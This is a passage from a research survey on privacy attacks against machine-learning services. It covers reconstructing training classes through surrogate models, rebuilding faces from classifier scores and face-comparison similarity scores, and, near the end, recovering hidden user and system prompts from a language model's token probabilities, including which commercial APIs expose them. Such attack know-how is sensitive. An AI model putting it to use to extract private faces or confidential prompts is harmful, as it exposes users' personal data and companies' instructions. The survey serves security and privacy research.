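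Zheng and colleagues tested the attack on small ten-class classifiers of digits, clothing and everyday objects. When the model had forgotten one class, the confidence-only attack correctly judged whether a class had been forgotten in 77.75% of cases on average, compared with about 98.5% for a white-box version. The researchers' baseline of 50% for random guessing is too low, because an attacker who always answered "not forgotten" would be right 90% of the time. Only the white-box attack beat that. When the model had forgotten three classes, the same answer would be right 70% of the time, and the confidence-only attack reached 75.89%.

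## Reconstructing a class by training a local copy

An attacker who searches directly for inputs with high scores must query the service at every step and start again for each person. The attacker can instead use the queries to train a surrogate model, then invert the surrogate, whose gradients can be computed without querying the service. The surrogate only imitates the target's answers, because solving for the target's exact weights is not yet practical for large deep networks.

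The attacker sends images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, records the confidence vectors $f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)$, and adjusts the surrogate *S* to reduce the average error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} H\big(f(x_m), S(x_m)\big), \qquad H(y, \hat{y}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i \log \hat{y}_i$$

The cross-entropy *H* is smallest when the surrogate's scores equal the target's. After training the surrogate, the attacker looks for an image that it scores highly for the chosen class.

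A surrogate is reliable only for images similar to those it was trained on, so the result depends heavily on what the attacker sends to the service. An attacker who has photographs of faces can send those, but in the agnostic black-box setting the attacker starts with only random numbers.

### Starting from noise

GAMIN, the attack by Aïvodji and colleagues, trains a surrogate and a generator together. Each round has three steps:

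1. The generator turns random latent vectors into 64 images. The attacker sends these to the target model, along with 64 images of pure noise, and records the scores.
2. The attacker updates the surrogate using the 128 replies.
3. The attacker freezes the surrogate and updates the generator so that the surrogate gives its images a higher score for the chosen class.

The last step needs no queries to the target, because the gradients pass through the surrogate instead. As the surrogate improves, its gradients become more useful for training the generator, and the target's scores on the generator's new images are used to improve the surrogate in the region that matters for the attack.

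Write $L_{\text{noise}}$ for the surrogate's cross-entropy on the noise images and $L_{\text{gen}}$ for its cross-entropy on the generated ones. The surrogate's loss, the quantity that its training reduces, is

$$L_S = L_{\text{noise}} - k\,L_{\text{gen}}$$

and after each round the balancing factor *k* changes to

$$k + \lambda\,(\gamma L_{\text{noise}} - L_{\text{gen}})$$

Aïvodji and colleagues set γ to 0.5 and λ to 0.01, and started *k* at 0.001. They adapted the formula from BEGAN, a method for training image generators in which a second network is trained to do well on real images and badly on generated ones. GAMIN uses noise in place of the real images. The balancing factor is meant to stop either network from getting too far ahead of the other. If the surrogate scored all the generator's images as equally bad, the generator could not learn how to improve.

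The minus sign is odd in a method for copying a model, because when *k* is positive, the surrogate learns to agree with the target on noise but disagree with it on generated images. It learns to agree on both only if *k* is negative. The published formula sets no lower limit on *k*, and a short calculation suggests that *k* soon becomes negative. For a ten-class model, an untrained surrogate that gives every class a score of 0.1 has a cross-entropy of about 2.30 on any image, so the first update would change *k* from 0.001 to about −0.01. If the software follows the formula exactly, the surrogate probably learns to agree with the target on both kinds of image for at least part of its training.

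The attacker can't check the results against private data, so GAMIN saves both networks whenever a convergence score improves. This score combines the surrogate's loss with a measure of how far the two networks are from the intended balance. The attacker then generates 1,000 images with the best-scoring saved generator, filters out patterns that most of the images don't share, and combines what remains into one picture by taking the median of each pixel.

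### What people recognised

Aïvodji and colleagues attacked five classifiers trained on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They showed the reconstructions to 13 people and asked which digit each one represented. An answer of "unable to decide" counted as wrong.

| Target model | Hidden layers | Accuracy on test digits | Surrogate fidelity | Correct guesses by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
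| Softmax regression | None | 83% | 0.91 | 55% |
| Perceptron | One | 91% | 0.73 | 49% |
| Larger perceptron | Two | 94% | 0.71 | 28% |
| Convolutional network | One convolutional, one ordinary | 99% | 0.83 | 27% |
| Deeper convolutional network | Two convolutional, one ordinary | 99% | 0.56 | 21% |

More than half the participants recognised six of the ten digits for the softmax regression, but only one for the deeper convolutional network. With 13 people and ten digits, 21% is about 27 correct answers out of 130, compared with 13 for random guessing. At least seven of the 27 were for that one digit.

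The researchers attribute the decline to the extra layers between the pixels and the classes. Reconstructions from the softmax regression had sharp features in the right places, while those from the convolutional networks were blurrier and more abstract.

Participants also knew they were looking at digits. In the strict agnostic setting, an attacker wouldn't know this and might not recognise a faint 3.

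### Why a faithful surrogate is not enough

Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate's scores *ŷ* match the target's scores *y*:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the size of a list of numbers. If size means the sum of absolute values, a surrogate with scores of 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14 has a fidelity of 0.80 to a target with scores of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Aïvodji and colleagues write that in practice they used 1 minus the mean absolute error. With ten scores that sum to 1, however, that formula can't give a fidelity below 0.8, so the reported values probably come from the ratio.

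They conclude that high fidelity is necessary for a successful attack but not sufficient. The results for individual digits clearly support the claim that it is not sufficient. Against the smaller perceptron, the surrogate's fidelity was 0.74 in the attack on the digit 3 and 0.75 in the attack on the digit 1. All 13 people recognised the 3, but only two recognised the 1. The evidence that high fidelity is necessary is thinner, because only one of the ten attacks had low fidelity. In that attack, on the digit 9, the fidelity was 0.36 and one person recognised the result.

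Fidelity is a poor guide partly because the researchers measured it on 64 images of random noise. A real attacker could do the same, but a surrogate can match the target on noise and still differ from it on handwriting. The surrogate's own classifications are no better a guide. It assigned every generated image to the intended digit for three of the five targets, including the deeper convolutional network, whose reconstructions people mostly failed to recognise.

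The generator's outputs also tended towards the class average rather than any particular example. The average of many photographs of one person, taken from the same angle, may still identify that person.

Aïvodji and colleagues tested GAMIN with faces on models that sorted official portraits of members of parliament into six skin-colour categories. They did not test it on a classifier with one class per person. The reconstructions from a convolutional network showed faint facial outlines. Those from a softmax regression had clearer outlines, including clothes, although that model classified only 33% of test portraits correctly. Neither set revealed the skin colour of the category. The researchers compare the result to property inference, which reveals general facts about a training set, such as what kind of pictures it contains.

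### The cost of knowing nothing

GAMIN needed 2,500 rounds on average, or about 320,000 queries per attack. At 70 milliseconds each, the queries would take a little over six hours. Each attack reconstructs one class, so reconstructing all ten digits would take about 3.2 million queries. If the average held for the face classifier in the running example, reconstructing all 1,000 people would take 320 million.

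GAMIN needs many of these queries because it doesn't know what type of model it is attacking. The softmax regression, for example, has 784 inputs, so an attacker who guessed its type correctly and received exact scores could in principle work out the differences between its classes' weights from 785 replies. GAMIN sends several hundred times as many queries but can use the same method for every target.

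Other researchers have copied deep networks without data, usually without then inverting the copy. *MisGUIDE* (2024) describes two such methods, MAZE and DFME, which train a generator to find images on which the surrogate and the target disagree most, since these show where the surrogate needs correcting. Training the generator requires the target's gradients, which the attacker has to estimate from queries. *CaBaGe* (2024) identifies this as the reason DFME needs so many queries, and *MisGUIDE* puts the total for such methods at about 20 million. One copy can be used for every class, so these methods could still need fewer queries per person than GAMIN.

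Later methods need fewer queries or work with labels alone, and research continues in papers such as *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025). A better copy would remove only part of GAMIN's difficulty, because an attacker without photographs would still need a way to limit the search to recognisable images.

### Random faces miss most people

An attacker who knows that the target model recognises faces can send it faces from a public generator. These are much closer to the private photographs than noise is, but Li and colleagues found that they cover the private classes very unevenly. Their test, described earlier, used a ResNet50 network trained on 8,631 people from a collection called VGGFace2. Of these people, 65.9% were not the top match for any of 20,000 generated faces. The table gives the share missed for different numbers of faces. Its second column is a calculated comparison,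 the share with no match if each face were equally likely to match anyone:

| Generated faces sent | Missed if matches were even | Missed with a CelebA generator | Missed with an FFHQ generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 75% | 88% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 56% | 82% | 76% |
| 10,000 | 31% | 75% | 66% |
| 20,000 | 10% | 66% | 54% |

With 20,000 faces from the CelebA generator, only 9% of people got five or more matches, while a few got far more than the average. Li and colleagues think this is because CelebA contains only some of the combinations of facial features found in VGGFace2. New faces from the same generator mostly match the people who already have many matches. FFHQ is more varied and covers more people, but a more advanced generator trained on the same photographs made little difference.

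The surrogate is trained on many examples of a few people and none of most others. Confidence scores partly make up for the missing examples. A generated face whose top match is person 400 also has a score for person 17, so each reply contains a little information about everyone. With labels alone, the attacker would learn nothing specific about people who were never the top match.

### How SMILE trains its surrogate

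SMILE, Li and colleagues' attack, sends the target only 2,500 generated faces to train the surrogate, far too few to train a face recognition network from scratch. The attacker instead downloads a network already trained to tell other people's faces apart and teaches it the target's classes.

The attacker retrains only the last two layers, because retraining the whole network on so few examples badly damages its ability to recognise faces. When Li and colleagues retrained the whole network using the CelebA generator, its accuracy on the private photographs was 0.4%, compared with 2.6% when they retrained only the final layer.

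SMILE makes three changes to ordinary imitation to get more from the 2,500 replies:

- **Several classifiers.** The surrogate has three sets of final layers and averages their scores. A penalty discourages the three from giving the same scores, so that they learn different things from the replies.
- **Extra weight on the top match.** The surrogate learns to match the full confidence vector, and also gets a smaller penalty for missing the target's top label.
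- **More weight for rare people.** SMILE counts how often each person appears among the ten highest scores across all the replies. If the top match for a face has appeared *c* times, that face gets the weight

$$W = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.9^{\,c+1}}$$

A face whose top match appears only once has a weight of 0.53, about five times the 0.10 given to a face whose top match appears 50 times. Using the top ten scores instead of the top one also distinguishes people who often come close to being the best match from those who rarely do.

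Adding these changes one at a time raised the surrogate's accuracy on the private photographs from 2.6% to 5.3%, 6.2% and 8.9%. These figures are low, but a random guess among 8,631 people would be right about 0.01% of the time. With the FFHQ generator, accuracy rose from 6.8% to 20.5%. Li and colleagues needed the private data to measure accuracy, so a real attacker would not know how accurate the surrogate was.

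### Finishing with a short search

A surrogate that is right 8.9% of the time is too inaccurate to rely on alone, so SMILE uses it only to find a good starting point. The attacker runs the white-box version of MIRROR on the surrogate, following its gradients to a face that scores highly for the chosen person. The attacker then continues the search on the target model, using about 1,000 queries per person.

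This final search uses NGOpt, a software tool that works without gradients and selects a search method based on the number of values to adjust and the number of queries available. For SMILE, it selected an evolutionary method, which makes small random changes to the current best candidate and keeps those that improve the score. The attack limits how far the generator's style values can move from their usual range, but allows more movement than in the surrogate stage because the starting face may have some features wrong.

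SMILE uses the same 2,500 training queries for everyone, so it needs 3,500 queries for one person and 52,500 for 50. Li and colleagues count 80,000 queries per person for RLB-MI, or 4 million for 50 people. Their per-person count is twice the number of attempts that Han and colleagues reported.

They tested the attacks on 49 people from VGGFace2, using the ResNet50 network as the target. The attack accuracies were:

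| Attack | Access | CelebA generator | FFHQ generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMILE | Confidence-only | 44.2% | 68.7% |
| RLB-MI | Confidence-only | 42.9% | 63.3% |
| MIRROR | Confidence-only | 24.5% | 44.9% |
| MIRROR | White-box | 63.3% | 81.6% |
| PPA | White-box | 100% | 98.0% |

With the CelebA generator, RLB-MI succeeded for 21 of the 49 people, and SMILE succeeded for an average of just under 22 over three runs. The difference is too small to show that SMILE reconstructs faces better. RLB-MI did slightly better on an easier measure, whether the right person was among the evaluation classifier's top five matches. SMILE's clear advantage here is needing far fewer queries.

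Attack accuracy may also overstate how well RLB-MI works. Li and colleagues found that some of its images were badly distorted even though the evaluation classifier identified them as the right person with high confidence. Against another target network, SphereFace, which recognises 10,575 people, RLB-MI succeeded for nobody with the CelebA generator, while SMILE succeeded for 39% to 52%, depending on which network the attacker started from.

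Much of PPA's lead of 56 percentage points over SMILE comes from PPA being a stronger attack, rather than from its white-box access. SMILE runs MIRROR on its surrogate, and even with white-box access to the real model, MIRROR reached only 63.3%, compared with PPA's 100%. A perfect surrogate therefore would not by itself have brought SMILE close to 100%.

### Surrogates trained on labels

An attacker can also train a surrogate when the target returns only labels. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, 2023) does this with an attack called LOKT, which needs public photographs of the same kind as the private ones. Nguyen and colleagues first considered using the target to label the photographs, but very few of these photographs resembled some of the people in the private data.

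LOKT instead trains a generator that takes a class as well as a latent vector. The target labels each generated image, and a surrogate learns from these labels. The generator learns from the surrogate to produce images of whichever class the attacker requests, which spreads the examples more evenly across classes. The attacker can then run any white-box attack on the surrogate. Nguyen and colleagues report that LOKT beat the previous best label-only attack by more than 15% on all their benchmarks.

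It is surprising that this works, because labels don't show how confident the target is. Nguyen and colleagues found that images the surrogate scored highly usually scored highly on the target too. They attribute this to the order in which networks learn. Clear, typical faces are easy to fit, so the surrogate becomes confident about them early in training, and the target tends to be confident about the same faces. Unusual images, which the target classifies with low confidence, rarely get high scores from the surrogate.

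Li and colleagues object that such attacks need at least one image that the target labels as the chosen person. That is realistic with 1,000 people, but with 8,631, more than half still had no match after 40,000 generated faces. They suggest that a label-only attacker would do better to attack the people who get the most matches. When they tried this with the CelebA generator and 2,500 queries, attacks using their surrogates alone were 16% to 22% accurate against the ResNet50 network.

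Some people are exposed whichever generator the attacker uses. Li and colleagues listed the 300 people with the most matches for each of the two generators, and 63 people were on both lists. Unrelated lists would share about ten people. An attacker can therefore find some of the easiest targets before trying to reconstruct anyone.

### What outside data is worth

GAMIN used about 320,000 queries to reconstruct one of ten digits, while SMILE used 3,500 to reconstruct one of 8,631 people in much larger pictures. SMILE's downloaded generator already produces faces, and its downloaded recognition network already distinguishes them, so its queries only have to connect facial features to the target's classes. GAMIN has to learn the equivalent for digits from the target's replies. The two studies used different targets and measures of success, though, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much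 the outside data contributes.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, made a more direct comparison. Their attacker knows what the classes mean and asks a public image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, for pictures of each one. The attacker keeps the pictures that the target labels correctly, adds noisy versions of some of them, and uses the target's replies to train both a surrogate and an inversion network, which turns confidence vectors back into images. The researchers then repeated the attack with random noise in place of the pictures:

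| Private data | Surrogate accuracy, noise | Surrogate accuracy, generated pictures | Inversion accuracy, noise | Inversion accuracy, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 60.7% | 98.1% | 47.6% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR10 objects | 38.3% | 82.6% | 28.5% | 60.8% |
| Skin cancer, two classes | 82.3% | 90.1% | 51.2% | 78.1% |

Generated images worked better than noise in every case, and on the skin cancer images the noise version did little better than a coin toss at inversion. The inversion figures are the share of reconstructions that the target model itself classified correctly, which is a weaker test than checking them with a separate evaluation classifier. The noise attack was simpler than GAMIN because it didn't use the replies to choose better images.

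Ye and colleagues call their attack data-free because the attacker collects no data, but the image generator was trained on a huge collection of pictures. They worried that this collection might have included the test data sets, so they made a new data set from videos of cats, dogs and birds. The attack still produced a surrogate with 86.1% accuracy.

The approach depends on the generator being able to draw each class. It can draw a cat on request, but not a private individual from a name unless it has learned that person's appearance. The limitation is clear in Ye and colleagues' label-only version, where the attacker picks one of the generated pictures for a class as the reconstruction, so its details come from the generator and not from the private data.

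Comparing two attacks on face recognition systems, neither of which uses a surrogate, shows a similar benefit from outside data. *Black-Box Face Recovery from Identity Features* (2020) builds a face by adding soft, round blobs to a blank picture, keeping those that bring it closest to the victim's embedding. It uses no photographs of other people, but takes up to 300,000 queries. The later attack by Razzhigaev and colleagues combines 1,024 eigenfaces computed from FFHQ and takes about 40,000 queries. They compared the two by replacing real photographs with reconstructions in a standard test of whether two pictures show the same person. The recognition model FaceNet was right for 75% of pairs with the blob method and 92% with eigenfaces, compared with 99% for real photographs and 50% for guessing.

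Outside data can be more useful than the private data for training a surrogate. When Li and colleagues sent the ResNet50 network 2,500 of its own private photographs, the resulting surrogate was 8.2% accurate, compared with 8.9% using faces from the CelebA generator and 20.5% using faces from the FFHQ generator. With 10,000 images, the private photographs did slightly better than the FFHQ faces, at 33.2% compared with 32.3%.

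They attribute this to the target's confidence. A private photograph of person 400 gets a score close to 1 for that person, which leaves almost no difference among the scores for the other 8,630 people. A stranger's face gets lower, more evenly spread scores, which show how much it resembles many different people. When the attacker can send only a few images, those scores are more informative than a confident answer.

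## Recovering a particular input from the scores it produced

When someone sends a photograph of a stranger to the face classifier, the 1,000 scores it returns show how much the stranger resembles each person the model was trained to recognize. An attacker who has those scores but not the photograph can try to reconstruct the photograph from them. The scores might come from a social media post, or from the logs of a company that deleted its customers' pictures but kept the scores because they looked harmless.

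Researchers have tried this on three kinds of service. In each case the private data is an input to the model, and it need not have been in the training data. A related attack, on models that the provider updates, exposes training data instead:

| Service | What the attacker reads | What the attack exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | The confidence vector for a hidden picture | An input |
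| Face comparison | Similarity scores between a hidden face and known faces | An input, the face that a user enrolled |
| Language model | Probabilities of the next word after a hidden prompt | An input |
| Classifier that the provider updates | Scores for the same pictures before and after the update | New training data |

### Running a classifier backwards

An attacker could search for an image whose scores match the victim's, but would need a new search for every victim. Yang and colleagues instead train an inversion network. The attacker sends auxiliary images to the service, records the scores, and trains the network to reconstruct each image from its scores. The attacker then runs the network on the victim's scores to estimate the victim's image.

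Write $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for the auxiliary images, *f* for the target model and *G* for the inversion network. Training looks for the *G* that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \big\lVert G(\mathrm{trunc}_m(f(a_j))) - a_j \big\rVert^2$$

The double bars measure the difference between two images, pixel by pixel. The function trunc keeps the *m* largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With *m* = 2, for example, the scores (0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2, 0.09) become (0.6, 0, 0, 0.2, 0).

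Truncating the score vectors during training is for attackers who have only the top few scores. A network trained on full vectors learns to rely on small differences among hundreds of tiny scores. If most of those scores are replaced with zeros, the vector is unlike anything in its training data, and Yang and colleagues found that the network produced meaningless pictures. A network trained on truncated vectors learns to use only the top scores.

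They also found that the network worked better with the logarithms of the scores than with the raw scores. Softmax squeezes most scores close to zero, and taking logarithms recovers the logits up to a constant.

The main target was the 530-person face classifier described earlier. For auxiliary data, Yang and colleagues used 195,727 photographs of 9,881 other celebrities, after removing the 296 who appeared in both collections. The inversion network produced recognisable faces from the top 10, 50 or 100 scores as well as from all 530, even for photographs that were not in the classifier's training data.

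Fewer scores gave a more generic face. One hidden photograph showed a person from the side. The reconstructions from 10 and 50 scores showed the face from the front, and the one from 100 scores showed it from the side. The squared error in the training objective probably explains much of this. For a given set of scores, the output with the lowest expected error is the average of the auxiliary images that would produce those scores. When the attacker has only ten scores, many different images fit them, and averaging removes details such as the angle of the head.

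A test with handwritten digits shows that the network can reconstruct classes missing from its auxiliary data. The target recognised five of the ten digits, and the attacker had images of only the other five. The reconstructions still resembled the target's digits. But Yang and colleagues judged all these reconstructions by eye, from randomly chosen examples, so they give no success rate to compare with the attack accuracies in earlier sections.

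Querying the service once for each of the 195,727 photographs would cost the attacker about $196 at $0.001 per query. After that, the attacker can reconstruct any number of victims' pictures without contacting the service again.

The same method can expose training data if the attacker sets *m* to 1. The network then learns to generate a face from a single class and its score. To reconstruct person 17, for example, the attacker enters 1 for that person and 0 for everyone else. Yang and colleagues produced front-facing portraits this way, even though the training photographs showed people from many angles.

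They also considered a dishonest provider that trains the classifier and the inversion network together, so that the scores preserve more of the customer's picture. On faces, this cut the average reconstruction error from 0.1072 to 0.0085, while the classifier's accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.8%. But the provider could do equally well with an honestly trained classifier by adding public celebrity photographs to the inversion network's training data, which had contained only the classifier's own training photographs. This reduced the error to 0.0083, probably because, as explained earlier for surrogate models, a classifier is too confident about its own training photographs for their scores to be very informative.

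### Face comparison as a set of equations

Many face recognition services compare two faces and return one similarity score. A bank, for example, might enrol a customer's face and compare it with a new selfie at each login. The score measures how closely the two faces' embeddings, which security researchers call templates, point in the same direction. The private input here is the enrolled face.

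Suppose a template has *n* numbers and a length of 1. Write *y* for the hidden template and $x_i$ for the template of the *i*-th known face. Their similarity is

$$s_i = x_i \cdot y = x_{i1}y_1 + x_{i2}y_2 + \dots + x_{in}y_n$$

If the attacker knows $x_i$, each score gives a linear equation in the *n* unknown numbers of *y*. With *n* exact scores from sufficiently different faces, the attacker could solve for the whole template, as one can for the weights of a logistic regression.

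Fewer scores than the template has numbers can be enough, because a service accepts any face that is similar enough. For example, if the hidden template is (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) and two known faces have templates (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), their scores are 0.48 and 0.60, the first two numbers of the hidden template. An attacker who sets the third number to zero and rescales the result to length 1 gets an estimate with a similarity of 0.77 to the real template. That is above the thresholds of 0.52 to 0.55 that *Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) gives for four open-source recognition models, set so that only one wrong face in a million would pass.

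For a template of 512 numbers, scores against 100 faces in random directions would give an estimate whose similarity to the true template is about √(100/512), or 0.44. Faces are not spread evenly over all directions, so well-chosen known faces give a better estimate. In tests with no other source of error, Kim, Paik and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.53 for the faces used in an earlier attack and 0.64 for the best 100 directions.

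A commercial service does not reveal the templates $x_i$, so the attacker calculates them with a public recognition model. This works because well-trained models arrange faces in roughly the same way, but the differences between models introduce some error. The attacker also needs a network to turn the estimated template into a picture, which adds more error. For the earlier attack, the average similarity fell from 0.53 to 0.46 with the network's error alone and to 0.33 with both errors.

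### From 50,000 scores to 100

*Darker than Black-Box* (2021) describes itself as the first demonstration that an attacker could recover recognisable faces from similarity scores alone. Attacks of that period searched by trial and error and typically needed more than 50,000 queries. In *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, Kim, Tan and colleagues (2024) replaced the search with the equations above and needed 100 queries. The attacker chooses all 100 faces in advance, so no query depends on an earlier score. They attacked three commercial services, AWS CompareFaces, Face++ and Kairos, and five open-source models. On one of the open-source models, more than 96% of the reconstructed faces passed as the victim.

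Later studies kept the limit of 100 scores per victim and improved the results on Amazon's service. Its scores run up to 100. The default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends 99 for law enforcement. The table gives the share of the attacker's faces that the service matched to the victim:

| Study | Threshold of 80 | Threshold of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2024 | 21–30% | Under 1% in a later repetition |
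| *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, 2025 | Over 93% | Up to 13.7% |
| Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026 | 99.9–100% | 93–97% |

The middle row comes from Kim and colleagues (2025), whose method lets an attacker choose features of the new face, such as its apparent gender. The 2026 attack reduced all the errors described above, which made even the strictest threshold ineffective in these tests. About 50 scores were enough for some success at a threshold of 99. Three older trial-and-error attacks, including one by Razzhigaev and colleagues, succeeded only about 1% of the time when limited to 100 queries, even at a looser threshold.

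### A match is not a likeness

These studies count an attack as successful if the service accepts the new face as the victim, even if a person would not recognise the victim in it. Kim, Paik and colleagues write that their faces look unlike the targets, although some scored higher than a second genuine photograph of the target. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, the visual mismatch was deliberate. These attacks recover enough of the template to impersonate someone, which is a serious security failure, but they are weaker evidence that an attacker could find out what an unknown person looks like.

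An attacker might instead run the reconstructed face through another recognition system to learn whose it is. Wenger, Falzon and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Privacy Risks from Feature Vector Reconstruction Attacks*, tested this with faces rebuilt from the templates themselves, which contain more information than scores. They enrolled 5,000 people in Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial systems. Even with the best of four reconstruction methods, the right person was among the top five matches less than 5% of the time. Those methods are now several years old, and Kim, Tan and colleagues, who tested whether their own reconstructions transfer to other models, report evidence that they capture identifying features.

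The attacks also depend on who can read the scores. A customer logging in to a bank normally sees only whether the comparison succeeded. Paik, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* that commercial services give scores against enrolled faces only to authorised parties, such as the company running the login system. They add that security standards often treat an attacker with such access as unrealistic. Kim, Paik and colleagues are more concerned about insiders, such as developers who can read the service's raw replies.

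Paik, Hwang and colleagues therefore studied an outsider who buys access to the same commercial service and compares only their own pictures. The attacker can use the scores for every pair to work out the templates up to a rotation, so the angles between them are correct but their overall orientation is unknown. The attacker can then design faces that resemble as many people as possible, though this attack does not recover anyone's hidden photograph. Within 30 login attempts, these faces succeeded up to 9.5 times as often as ordinary faces would. If one wrong face in 100,000 normally passes, the chance of getting in within 30 attempts is still below 0.3%.

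Hiding the scores makes reconstruction harder but not impossible. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates* (2025) recovers an enrolled template using only accepted and rejected attempts, and reports that the reconstructed faces pass more than 98% of the time. The attacker must be able to submit enough faces, so a limit on login attempts would prevent the attack.

### Hidden prompts and next-token probabilities

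A language model is also a kind of classifier. Its input is a text, and its classes are the tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary. At each step, it gives every token a probability of coming next. The private input is the prompt, which may contain a customer's personal details or a company's confidential instructions to the model.

*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes two attackers. The first is a customer of a web service who wants the system prompt, the instructions the company places before each customer's text. This attacker can collect replies to many questions. The second operates one of the computers that share the work of running a model, and sees a single output from another user's prompt.

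In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked whether the probabilities for just one next token reveal the text before it. They first replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia passages. Even when the word was far from the end of the passage, the swap changed the probabilities, mostly those of very unlikely tokens.

Researchers also trained an inversion network for text, much like the one for images. They ran 2.33 million prompts, each at most 64 tokens long, through Llama 2 and recorded the probability it gave each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary of coming next. They then trained a smaller language model to reconstruct the prompts from these probabilities. It recovered 27% of unseen prompts word for word from the base version of Llama 2 and 23% from the chat version.

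Many of the other reconstructions had the right topic and structure but the wrong names. A question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize was reconstructed as one about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. An attacker may learn from such a result what kind of question someone asked, but could be badly misled about who it concerned.

### Using more steps and fewer numbers

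The probabilities at one step are a large but repetitive set of numbers. Just before the last layer, a language model summarises the text so far in a hidden state *h*, a list of *D* numbers. The last layer gives token *i* the logit $w_i \cdot h$, where $w_i$ is a list of weights, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_i$. Subtracting the logarithms of two probabilities, as with confidence scores, gives

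$$\log p_i - \log p_k = (w_i - w_k) \cdot h$$

Each difference is a linear equation in the hidden state, so *D* suitable differences contain as much information about that state as the full list of probabilities. The attacker doesn't know the weights, but they are the same for every prompt, so an inversion network can learn to use the differences directly.

In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) reduce the number of probabilities an attacker needs from each step of the model's reply. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, they estimate that about 4,600 would be enough, instead of 100,277. This makes it practical to use many steps, which helps because a reply often repeats or paraphrases the prompt, and some parts of the prompt affect only later words. In one example, the inversion network identified the word "afraid"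 in the prompt only when the model was about to write "fear".

The table gives the share of prompts recovered word for word from the chat version of Llama 2. The first column of results is for an earlier method that uses only the text of the reply:

| Hidden prompts | Text only | Probabilities at one step (Morris and colleagues) | Probabilities at 64 steps (Nazir and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
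| Same collection as the training prompts | 21.1% | 23.4% | 51.1% |
| Requests for computer code | 16.9% | 8.2% | 60.5% |
| Conversations from a safety data set | 1.2% | 6.6% | 13.0% |

Probabilities from a single step were no better than text for code requests and only slightly better for prompts like those in training. The large gains came from combining probabilities with many steps.

System prompts were much harder to recover than ordinary prompts. Nazir and colleagues measured the overlap between the tokens in the true and reconstructed prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The overlap was 89 for ordinary prompts from the training collection, but only 38 and 34 for two collections of system prompts. Further training on 50 examples from each system prompt collection raised the latter two scores to 51 and 44. The researchers think that chat models are harder to invert because their training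 discourages them from repeating their instructions.

An inversion network also works best on the model it was trained for. When Nazir and colleagues applied theirs to a different company's model, Mistral 7B Instruct, the overlap for ordinary prompts was 38, compared with 61 for the text-only method. An attacker would therefore normally have to train a network for the target model, which means first running a very large number of known prompts through it. In both studies, the researchers ran the models on their own computers, which made this easier than it would be through a paid service.

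### Which services return token probabilities

OpenAI offers token probabilities for some models, according to developers on its forum. In the thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer confirms that GPT-4.1 nano returns the 20 most likely tokens at each step. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, from January 2026, reports that those two models return probabilities when the customer switches reasoning off. With reasoning on, OpenAI's models generally return an error instead. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes the error message for the GPT-5 series, and *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction back to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

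Google's Gemini does not return log probabilities to customers who use its OpenAI-compatible request format, according to a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* on Google's developer forum. The reply does not cover Gemini's own format.

Twenty probabilities per step are far fewer than the thousands that Nazir and colleagues need. When Morris and colleagues withheld some of the probabilities, their reconstructions were poor unless almost all of them remained. This result may overstate the protection that withholding probabilities gives, because they had trained their inversion network on complete lists. Yang and colleagues' work with images suggests that a network trained on only the top 20 would do better.

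Some services also let customers raise or lower the chance of a chosen token, a setting called logit bias. An attacker can work out a token's probability, even if the service returns only text, by finding how large a boost the token needs to become the model's first choice. This takes several queries for each token. At ten queries each, the method of Morris and colleagues would take 320,000 queries for one step of Llama 2. Nazir and colleagues noted in 2025 that some companies had withdrawn the setting but others still offered it.

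### New training data revealed by an update

Salem, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) showed in *Updates-Leak* that changes in a model's scores can reveal information about its training data, which the attacks on prompts and enrolled faces do not. If the provider of the face classifier adds a few photographs and trains the model a little further, the model's scores for every picture shift slightly, in a way that depends on which photographs were added.

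The attacker sends the same 100 images before and after the target model's update and subtracts one set of scores from the other. With ten classes, this gives 1,000 differences. To learn how the differences relate to the update data, the attacker trains a local model of the same kind, makes 10,000 copies, and updates each copy with different data. The attacker then trains a network on these examples to predict the target's update data from the differences in its scores. Besides scores and shapes, the main version of the attack needs the target model's architecture and data from the same distribution as the private training data.

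When the update consisted of one image, the attack identified its class 96% of the time for CIFAR10 objects and 68% of the time for MNIST digits, compared with 10% for guessing. The attack also produced an approximate reconstruction of the image. To check that this was more than a typical member of the class, Salem and colleagues compared its error with that of a randomly chosen image of the same class. The random image's error was 2.1 times as large for CIFAR10 and 1.2 times as large for MNIST, where images of the same class look much more alike.

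The attack was weaker when the update contained 100 images. It identified the most common class in a CIFAR10 update 29% of the time, about three times the rate expected from guessing. Its reconstructions of the 100 images were still closer to the originals than the average pictures of each class were, but for digits the difference in error was only about 5%.

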